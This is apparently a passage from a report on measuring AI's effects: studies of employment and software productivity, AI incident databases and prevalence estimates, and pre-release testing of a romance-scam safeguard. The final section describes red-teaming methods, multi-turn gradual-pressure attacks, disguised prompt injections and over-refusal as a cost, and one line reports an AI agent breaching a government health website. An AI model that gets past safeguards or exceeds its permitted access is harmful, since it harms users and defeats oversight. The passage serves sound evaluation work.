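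Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as it had in the United States, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33) of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

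That limit is less firm than it looks, because many people used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. At those workplaces, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily, compared with 76% and 18% where employers encouraged use. If daily use by everyone would reduce young workers' share of jobs from 8% to 6.4%, and the effect is proportional to use, the 11-point difference in daily use between the two groups would lower the share by about 0.18 points, too little for the study to detect.

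Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses anything that affects both, a problem economists call the missing intercept. For example, firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, whether or not they had adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard have some evidence that shared effects are small. The 11 occupations kept a 20% share of hours and earnings in the economy, and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their pay. But we would learn little from either figure about young people whom nobody hired.

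| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters within exposed occupations |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main outcome | Employment by age | Earnings, hours and employment |
| Main result | 19% gap for ages 22 to 25 | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
| Main weakness | Other causes may affect exposed occupations | Effects shared by adopters and non-adopters cancel out |

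The headline numbers are therefore compatible, since one covers a single age group and the other covers chatbot users in general. Both studies find little change for most workers. They differ more on why young people's employment fell. The Danish results make it unlikely that employers' adoption of chatbots explained much of the decline in Denmark by the end of 2024. They do not show whether expectations about AI contributed, or whether the more capable agents of 2025 and 2026 have since changed AI's effect on employment.

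### From more code to slightly more software

A worker can do one task much faster without the employer producing much more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks how this speedup shrinks through each stage of software development. The study combines public records of work by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools.

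Developers often try a new tool just before a busy period, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with extra work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may use it in private. They also ran the analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on activity, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised it by about 23%. Interactive AI agents, which edit code alongside the developer, raised activity by 109%.

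The next table adds together the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, which work on a task without supervision.

| Measure | What it counts | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines changed | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | Saved bundles of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes sent to others for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate projects a developer works on | 1.5 times |
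| Releases | Packaged versions of the software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. In their model, if the earlier stage's output grows without limit, the next stage's output grows by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the weight of the earlier stage. If θ were a half, the limit would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

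The exact size of the drop is less certain. The 30% increase in releases is the sum of a 10% effect from autocomplete and a 20% effect from interactive agents, with no estimate for autonomous agents. Excluding autonomous agents from the commit figure too lowers it from 180% to about 145%, which is still far above 30%. The release results also exclude most of the sample, because they leave out developers who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting AI. Those who remain may be more active than average, and AI raised commits least among the most active developers. Some of the apparent drop from commits to releases may therefore come from comparing different people.

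The increase in commits also doesn't mean that total work rose as much, because it is an average of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise from 101 to 112, or about 11%.

App store data, which do not depend on GitHub, support the general pattern. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google Play. But people did not make more use of new apps during the apps' first three months, either in these stores or on the software site SourceForge. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which does not need to find customers.

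MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some human bottlenecks. The effect of one agent, Claude Code, on early adopters' commits rose when a stronger model came out in November 2025. To show that the bottlenecks are easing, researchers would need to find that software releases and use are also growing faster.

### Time that people believe they save

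Saving time on some tasks does not always let people produce more. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week. She could do 21% more work (40/33) if she could use those hours as productively as the rest, but her experiments may be limited by equipment or by how fast cells grow. Her backlog of untested hypotheses might then grow. The backlog could also grow while she tests more hypotheses than before, because AI helps her think of more. Counting her completed experiments would distinguish the two cases.

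People may also misjudge how much time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view", which times the task, with a "ledger view", which compares the whole process with and without AI, up to the point where someone uses the result. Suppose AI cuts the time to draft a report from three hours to one, but a colleague spends an extra 45 minutes checking it, and one report in ten contains a new error that takes five hours to fix. The saving is two hours per report on the stopwatch view but 45 minutes on the ledger view, after subtracting the 45 minutes of checking and an average of 30 minutes for fixing errors.

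The opposite mistake is to subtract the same correction twice. Lijo found this mistake in a measure he had proposed, which subtracted the time spent redoing failed work even though the recorded times already included it.

Surveys often leave unclear whether the time workers report saving with AI already excludes the time they spend checking and correcting its output. Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, who reported saving about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending more than six hours a week checking AI's output, fixing mistakes and rewriting prompts. If they had not already subtracted those hours, the net saving was less than five hours. While 75% of workers reported higher productivity, only 13% said their organisation had seen significant gains. Glean, which sells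 AI software, sponsors the institute that published the survey.

In a Gallup survey of 21,648 US employees, reported in Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم.. هل تعرف لماذا؟*, 52% of frequent AI users said they spent less time gathering information, while 21% said they spent more time checking and correcting output. Frequent users also often said their employers now expected more of them. Time saved can therefore turn into extra work rather than shorter hours. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent some of the time they saved on other tasks.

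Survey results can depend as much on who answers and when as on the question. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and reported savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Saves Workers Nearly An Hour A Day On Average*. But it surveyed them three to four weeks after they began using its tools, when some may still have been trying them out. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) describes another OpenAI study, in which 251 scientists estimated that they worked about twice as fast with ChatGPT. They had chosen to join a free programme for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Even so, about 45% of them had to spend time checking or correcting answers.

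Researchers can improve these estimates by asking about one recent piece of work, including the time everyone spent on it, and by checking some answers against calendars or project records.

### What other economic data can show

AI companies have detailed records of what people do with their products. Google has sorted 15 million interactions with its AI products by occupation and task, and the Anthropic Economic Index does something similar for Claude conversations. Such records can show whether people delegate a task or work through it with the model. Axios' *Google* (2026) concludes from Google's data that AI use has spread across many occupations, but that people mostly use Gemini as a collaborator and rarely hand over whole jobs.

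Usage records can't show whether the user's employer hired fewer people or produced more. Each company's records also cover only its own products and leave out non-users, so they contain no comparison group. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that Claude cut the time for work tasks by 80%. But people choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and a conversation doesn't record the checking they do afterwards. If those tasks took up 10% of someone's working time and needed no further checking, the person would save 8% of their working time overall.

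Firm surveys include non-users and ask directly about results, but managers may not notice small changes. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), the four-country survey, found that most executives reported no effect on productivity or employment, and that executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If employees used AI equally little and it doubled their output during that time, weekly output would rise by less than 4%, which managers could easily miss among normal changes in sales.

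Official statistics cover the whole economy, so researchers can use them to check whether a private sample is typical, as in the comparison with the US payroll data. These statistics usually do not record which workers use AI, however, and samples large enough to measure national employment can be too small to follow 22-year-olds in a single occupation.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI appear quickly and are easy to understand, but they depend on the reasons companies give. A company may cite AI rather than weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. The counts also miss the main change found in the US payroll study, because a firm can employ fewer young people without dismissing anyone. If 20 of its 100 junior staff leave or are promoted each year and it stops replacing them, it will have 20% fewer junior staff after a year without laying anyone off.

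### The data and rollouts that would help most

The US study has recent data on young workers but measures exposure instead of adoption, while the Danish study measures adoption but ends in 2024. A new round of the Danish survey, linked to registers for 2025 and 2026, would show whether the results have changed as the tools improved. The US Census Bureau already asks firms about AI use, and linking their answers to records of employment by age would show whether young people's jobs declined more at firms that had adopted AI. The linked data would be most informative if they also included how much each firm's employees use AI, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one person tries a chatbot or the whole firm has rebuilt its work around agents.

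Even with linked data, researchers wouldn't know why some firms adopted AI first. A staggered rollout can avoid this problem if a company or public agency that can't equip everyone at once chooses the order at random. Suppose an agency has 60 similar offices and gives AI to 20 of them in January, 20 in July and the last 20 the following January. For a year, researchers can use the offices still waiting to see what would have happened without AI. Because whole offices switch together, researchers can measure the time colleagues spend checking work, as well as completed cases, errors and new hires.

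Researchers need to choose comparisons carefully if AI's effect grows over time. Suppose AI raises an office's output by five percentage points in the first six months of use and by another five in the next six. If the first group of offices starts using AI in January and the second in July, both would gain five points between July and December, so comparing them would make AI appear to have no effect on the second group. Comparing the second group with the 20 offices still waiting for AI would give the correct estimate of five points.

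A government planning to subsidise AI for small firms could randomise the order in which regions receive the subsidy, and track employment among all young people living in each region. Most people look for work near home, so the regional totals would include many who moved from jobs exposed to AI to less exposed ones. A trial that randomised offices within one agency would miss what happens to people who fail to find a job there and look elsewhere. With only a few dozen regions, the estimates would be less precise, and a year might be too short for firms to reorganise their work.

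## Counting incidents and estimating how common harms are

Nobody keeps a complete register of people harmed by AI. Much of what researchers know about voice-cloning fraud, chatbot-related suicides and similar harms comes from incident databases, which editors or software compile mainly from the news. These databases can establish that a harm happens, and individual cases often show how, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is.

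The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms recorded in the database rises from 1% to 2%. The number of recorded incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), although the number of harms has risen by only 50% and each use is safer.

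The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the security blog RockCyber, which cites the 2026 AI Index. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny of AI. The totals alone can't show how large that part is.

### How the main sources differ

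The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors decide which ones describe the same event. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The categories are broad. In entries dated 10 November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classes an airline's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard.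 The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the lobbying because no specific event harmed or nearly harmed anyone.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains, so a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed. The tracker's severity ratings also need caution. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents in which two expert reviewers scored only 0.31 for agreement on severity, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

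AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding tool. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that figures such as the number of accounts a company bans also reflect its spending on detection. A company that searches thoroughly for misuse can therefore appear to have a bigger problem than one that makes little effort to find it.

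| Source | What it covers | How it finds cases | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Public submissions and editors' research | Incident numbers up to 1,618, end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Harms and plausible future harms | Language models sort news stories | About 18,935, November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Language models classify existing records | 1,600 |
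| Company threat reports | Misuse of the company's own products | Internal monitoring and investigation | No common total |

The OECD monitor held about 17,048 entries when the newest was dated 16 September, and it gained roughly 34 a day over the next 55 days. Some of the added entries may be older events, because the OECD is also reprocessing its records from before November 2024.

### Turning news reports into cases

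Researchers need to define a harm before they search for it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues offer a template in which researchers state the group, its exposure and the period over which they count harmful events. They apply it to conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these each year a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A count of deaths would be much smaller, yet news reports could call both "chatbot harm".

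Researchers must next decide whether AI contributed. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the event counts as a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count. Drug-safety reviewers grade the link between a medicine and an injury, for example as certain, probable or possible. AI researchers could use chat logs and court findings to grade the link between AI and each harm in the same way, and report how the total changes when they exclude cases with weaker links.

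Duplicates can distort a trend more than any of these judgements. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for their chatbot question, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later story about a lawsuit can become a separate entry, whereas the AI Incident Database attaches such a story to the original incident.

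The same search of the AI Incident Database shows why researchers should keep individual cases separate from population estimates. The two matches for 2024 described two harms, while the 12 for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

Researchers should also count incidents by when they happened rather than when an editor added them to the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the database gained 101 incidents from August to October 2025. The winter edition reports 108 for the following quarter, the spring edition 109, and the summer edition 148 for May to July 2026. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched its local press for older cases. Without them, the rise from the previous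 quarter would be 22% rather than 36%.

Incident counts for recent months tend to be too low, because some reports arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day.

### Estimating what the databases miss

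Autonomous vehicle collisions are a rare case where a news-based database can be checked against a fuller record. Companies that test these vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues found that, between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database had no more than four incidents a month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions a month. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a minor scrape may not be newsworthy. But the two monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.12), so the database was a poor guide even to the trend.

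Where no such record exists, researchers can estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

For example, one database holds 120 incidents, another holds 80, and 24 are in both. The first database therefore contains 24/80, or 30%, of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120/0.30 = 400. The general formula is:

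estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Together the databases contain 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), which leaves an estimated 224 that neither includes. Because the overlap is small, the estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 400 to 391, with a 95% confidence interval from about 280 to 500.

This calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other incident to appear in the second. That is rarely true when both rely on the press. If 1,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 400 of them, one database might pick up 30% of the covered incidents and the other, independently, 20%. They would then hold 120 and 80 incidents, with 24 in common. The formula again gives 400, which is the number newspapers covered, not the 1,000 that happened. The confidence interval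 doesn't account for this error.

Copying between databases makes the problem worse. If editors of the second database found 12 of the 24 shared incidents by reading the first, only 68 of its incidents were found independently, and 12 of those overlap. The estimate should then be 120 × 68/12 = 680. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes the same bias in records of deaths at sea. When news reports repeat other sources, the records seem more complete than they are, and the estimated total is too low.

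Other mistakes push the estimate up. If researchers miss 6 of the 30 matches because the two databases use different titles, they will estimate 400 incidents instead of 320. The estimate also rises if one database, like the OECD monitor, covers events that the other excludes. Researchers should apply one definition to both lists and check possible matches by hand. A source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or calls to a fraud helpline, would reduce the bias more than another news database would.

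### Dividing by use

Even a complete count of incidents can't show how common a harm is without a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI's products also have unusually many users and attract a lot of press coverage, so the count alone doesn't show that they are unusually dangerous.

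California also collects the number of miles that autonomous vehicles drive. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The decline was not statistically significant because there were so few incidents, but the count alone would not have shown it.

Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for conversations about suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues calculated one. They multiplied the estimated number of US chatbot users by OpenAI's estimate of the share who have such conversations in a week, then applied the failure rates OpenAI had reported for its models.

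| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times as high |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses grew. The estimate of millions of bad responses is probably too high, because the failure rates come from tests on deliberately challenging conversations. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for rough uncertainty in each number, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that the rate of harm fell while use grew, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, the change was too small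 to classify.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) divided reported injuries and malfunctions by the largest available estimate of the number of operations, which gives a lower bound on the rate. The same approach would work for AI when estimates of use disagree. For example, if 50 confirmed injuries occurred in somewhere between 1 and 2 million sessions, the rate is at least 25 per million, and unreported injuries could only raise it.

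The frequency of deliberate misuse is harder to estimate, because attackers don't report how often they try, and failed attacks leave few records. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids the denominator problem by comparing types of incident with each other. It groups reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which removes any growth in attention that affects all themes equally. But a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, if other themes grow faster.

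### Measuring prevalence from conversations, surveys and health records

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users for that December, so 0.15% would be about 1.3 million people a week. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

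The percentage depends on the period it covers. Over a year, the share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people had such conversations every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they were different people each week. A company could find the yearly figure by counting the distinct accounts that had such conversations during the year.

Small errors in detection also have a large effect on rare conditions. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, and a program correctly flags 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag about 1,350 people in crisis and 1,000 who are not. The apparent prevalence would be 0.235% instead of 0.15%. To correct this, clinicians can review random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and estimate both kinds of error. The correction is:

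true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.235% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.15%. A company that changes its detection program should run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as with a reworded survey question.

Surveys can cover every chatbot at once and include people who use none. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. In another, from spring 2025, 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Ordinary surveys can measure this kind of exposure because it is common, but they are too small to give a precise estimate for a crisis that affects 0.15% of people. A survey of 2,000 people would find about three cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 0.44%, and people in the worst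 condition are among the least likely to answer.

Health records contain diagnoses rather than guesses from text, and they include patients regardless of which chatbot they used. Researchers could search admissions for psychosis or self-harm and check the notes for mentions of chatbots. But a missing mention could mean either that the patient never used a chatbot or that the doctor never asked. If notes mention chatbot use in 20 of 10,000 admissions, at least 0.2% of those patients used one. A standard question at admission would fix this, although the records would still omit people who never sought treatment.

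### Why prevalence among users does not show that AI caused the harm

People who are already suicidal may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at night. OpenAI's 0.15% figure would include them even if the chatbot had no effect on them or helped them. The figure could also rise without more people being in crisis, if people became more willing to confide in a chatbot.

Comparing users with non-users would not settle the question, because the two groups may differ in age, loneliness or previous illness. Non-users also leave no chat logs, so researchers would have to measure crises the same way in both groups, for example from health records.

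Drug-safety researchers often compare each patient with themselves at other times, so that constant differences between people don't affect the comparison. Suppose 200 people each had one crisis during a year and used a chatbot heavily in three of the 12 months. If use and crises were unrelated, about 50 of the crises would fall in those months. If 80 did, the monthly rate would be twice as high during heavy use (80/3 against 120/9). But the approaching crisis may have led people to use the chatbot more. Weekly data on symptoms and use could help show which increased first, and chat logs could show whether the chatbot encouraged a plan or urged the person to get help.

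### What companies must report in the EU and California

News-based databases would matter less if companies had to report harms, as they do for vehicle tests in California. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both require such reports, but for a much narrower range of events than the databases cover.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 |
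|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers | Model providers | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | National authorities | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
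| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring and medical devices, while models with systemic risk are the most capable general-purpose ones. The EU act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition excludes many harms most people would call serious. They also note that reports go to different parts of the EU system and nobody has a duty to combine them.

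California's law covers catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control over a model. Harm counts as catastrophic if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify in California, but in the EU a death can be a serious incident if the system or model contributed to it. A voice-cloning scam that costs a family $13,000 would probably not qualify in either place.

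Similar laws are spreading. New York's takes effect in 2027 and is about as narrow as California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, says that SB 53 has also inspired a framework in Illinois, and that California still has to settle how to sort incident information. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reporting.

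These duties should reveal some severe events that journalists would have missed. They are less likely to show how common a harm is, partly because the incident clauses in the EU and California don't require companies to report how much people used the system. California's rules for autonomous vehicles require companies to report both collisions and miles driven, which is why researchers could calculate a collision rate.

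## Testing a safeguard before release

Incident reports come after the harm, but a developer can measure a safeguard's efficacy before release by hiring people to try to get past it and counting how often they succeed. The result depends heavily on who does the testing and what they count.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot with a safeguard meant to stop it from helping with romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to love someone to get their money.

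### Harm, actor and standard

The company should first write down the harm, who would try to cause it, and what the safeguard must achieve. For example, the standard could be that a fraudster without technical skills who tries for one evening has at most a 5% chance of getting a usable script, and that the chatbot refuses at most 1% of harmless requests about dating or fraud. "The chatbot resists misuse" would be too vague to test. The specific standard shows the company what kind of testers to hire and how long to give them. Its limit on refusing harmless requests also prevents the company from meeting the standard with a chatbot that refuses everything.

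Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer without such a list will probably test for the harms it already has filters for.

The testers' skill and resources should match those of the likely attacker. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators who make claims about expert misuse to use the strongest credible attack they can mount within a stated budget. Testing with simple requests would support only a narrower claim. Too large a budget can also mislead, by making a problem seem more likely or more serious than it is. If security researchers need a month to break the romance-scam safeguard, the company has learned little about whether an ordinary fraudster could break it in an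 evening.

### Five measures of a safeguard

The company sends the chatbot 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. It also gives five people without technical skills four hours each to get a usable script.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests that the chatbot declines | 970 of 1,000, or 97% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that produce the harmful help requested | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% |
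| Effort | Time or money needed to get the first harmful answer | Three of five testers succeed; median 2.5 hours |
| Usefulness | How much the answer would help someone cause harm, compared with what they could find elsewhere | Fraud investigators give the scripts 7 out of 10 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |

The refusal rate looks good, but 60% of the testers got what they wanted in an evening, when the standard allows 5%.

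Each measure needs a precise definition. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, counts a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines the forbidden part of a request. In a sample of 100 conversations that had all ended safely, an AI judge found 42 without an explicit refusal. An agent can avoid harm because it is confused or an action fails, and that protection may disappear with a more capable model.

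An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know how many attempts it covers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan in which attackers tried to influence AI systems with disguised malicious instructions. The probability of compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. If 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 equally strong, independent attacks works, each attack has about a 17% chance of success. If 94.3% is instead the average success rate of a single attack, the model is much easier to compromise.

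Specialists can score the answers for usefulness. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes a ten-point scale for laboratory instructions. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential. The institute also checked some of the instructions in a laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. However, the larger trial in which novices did laboratory work found no clear gain from AI, so a high score may overstate how much harm an answer would enable.

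A safeguard with a false positive rate of 4% can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most people who ask about dating or fraud are not fraudsters. If 100 of every 100,000 such requests are harmful, the safeguard blocks 97 of those and about 4,000 harmless ones, including some from people who fear that a parent is being scammed. Testers can discover this only if they include harmless requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, has 8,877 altered queries covering 21 methods of attack but no set of harmless requests, so it cannot measure over-refusal directly, as the paper acknowledges.

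Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the top score. But a single score can hide large differences between models. With two thirds of the weight on refusals, for example, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86%, the same as one that scores 86% on both. A hospital and a children's game developer might choose differently between them, so evaluators should publish both rates.

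### Why a high refusal rate can go with weak protection

A fraudster whose request is refused can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%.

Fraudsters can also work towards a request over several messages. Suppose testers hold 200 conversations with ten answers each, and 60 conversations contain one harmful answer. Then 97% of the 2,000 answers are safe, but the safeguard has failed in 30% of the conversations.

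Anthropic's paper of 13 November 2026, *Building strong safety evaluations*, draws on the company's experience of testing models and discusses both refusal rates and long conversations. According to Business Standard, the paper gives the example of a user who seeks help with a romance scam bit by bit while claiming to be helping a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal the purpose. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and reply to the tested model, and failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate.

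*CompanionSafe* (2026) uses a similar design to test AI companions, with 1,300 simulated dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns). A longer conversation has more chances to go wrong, even if the safeguard does not weaken. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, 13% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. In that case, only a rate above 13% would suggest that gradual pressure weakens the safeguard.

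Anthropic also argues that refusing can be harmful. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a refusal test but leave someone in a crisis without support. In biology and cybersecurity, the paper recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold details that would enable harm. Such an answer would count as a failure in the refusal rate, even when it is the right one.

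People rarely have time to read thousands of conversations, which is why the paper's advice on AI judges matters. An AI judge may favour longer answers or models from its own developer, or rate an answer safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. The romance-scam testers could have fraud investigators grade a random sample of conversations without seeing the judge's ratings. The sample should include conversations the judge rated safe, since checking only those rated unsafe would not reveal the harmful answers it missed.

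Anthropic also distinguishes tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused that behaviour. If the chatbot refuses 97% of harmful requests with its new filter and 95% without it, the filter adds only two percentage points to the refusal rate. The company has to run the same requests with the filter on and off to measure this difference.

### The rule of three

After fixing the faults, the company sends another 3,000 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. It still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance that all *n* attempts are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

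(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, which gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful answers this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

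The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show this. If one of the 3,000 attempts produces a harmful answer, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%. In its guidance on evaluation design, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and 100 for complex conversations. Those numbers are large enough to compare two models that fail often, but too small to show that a failure is rare.

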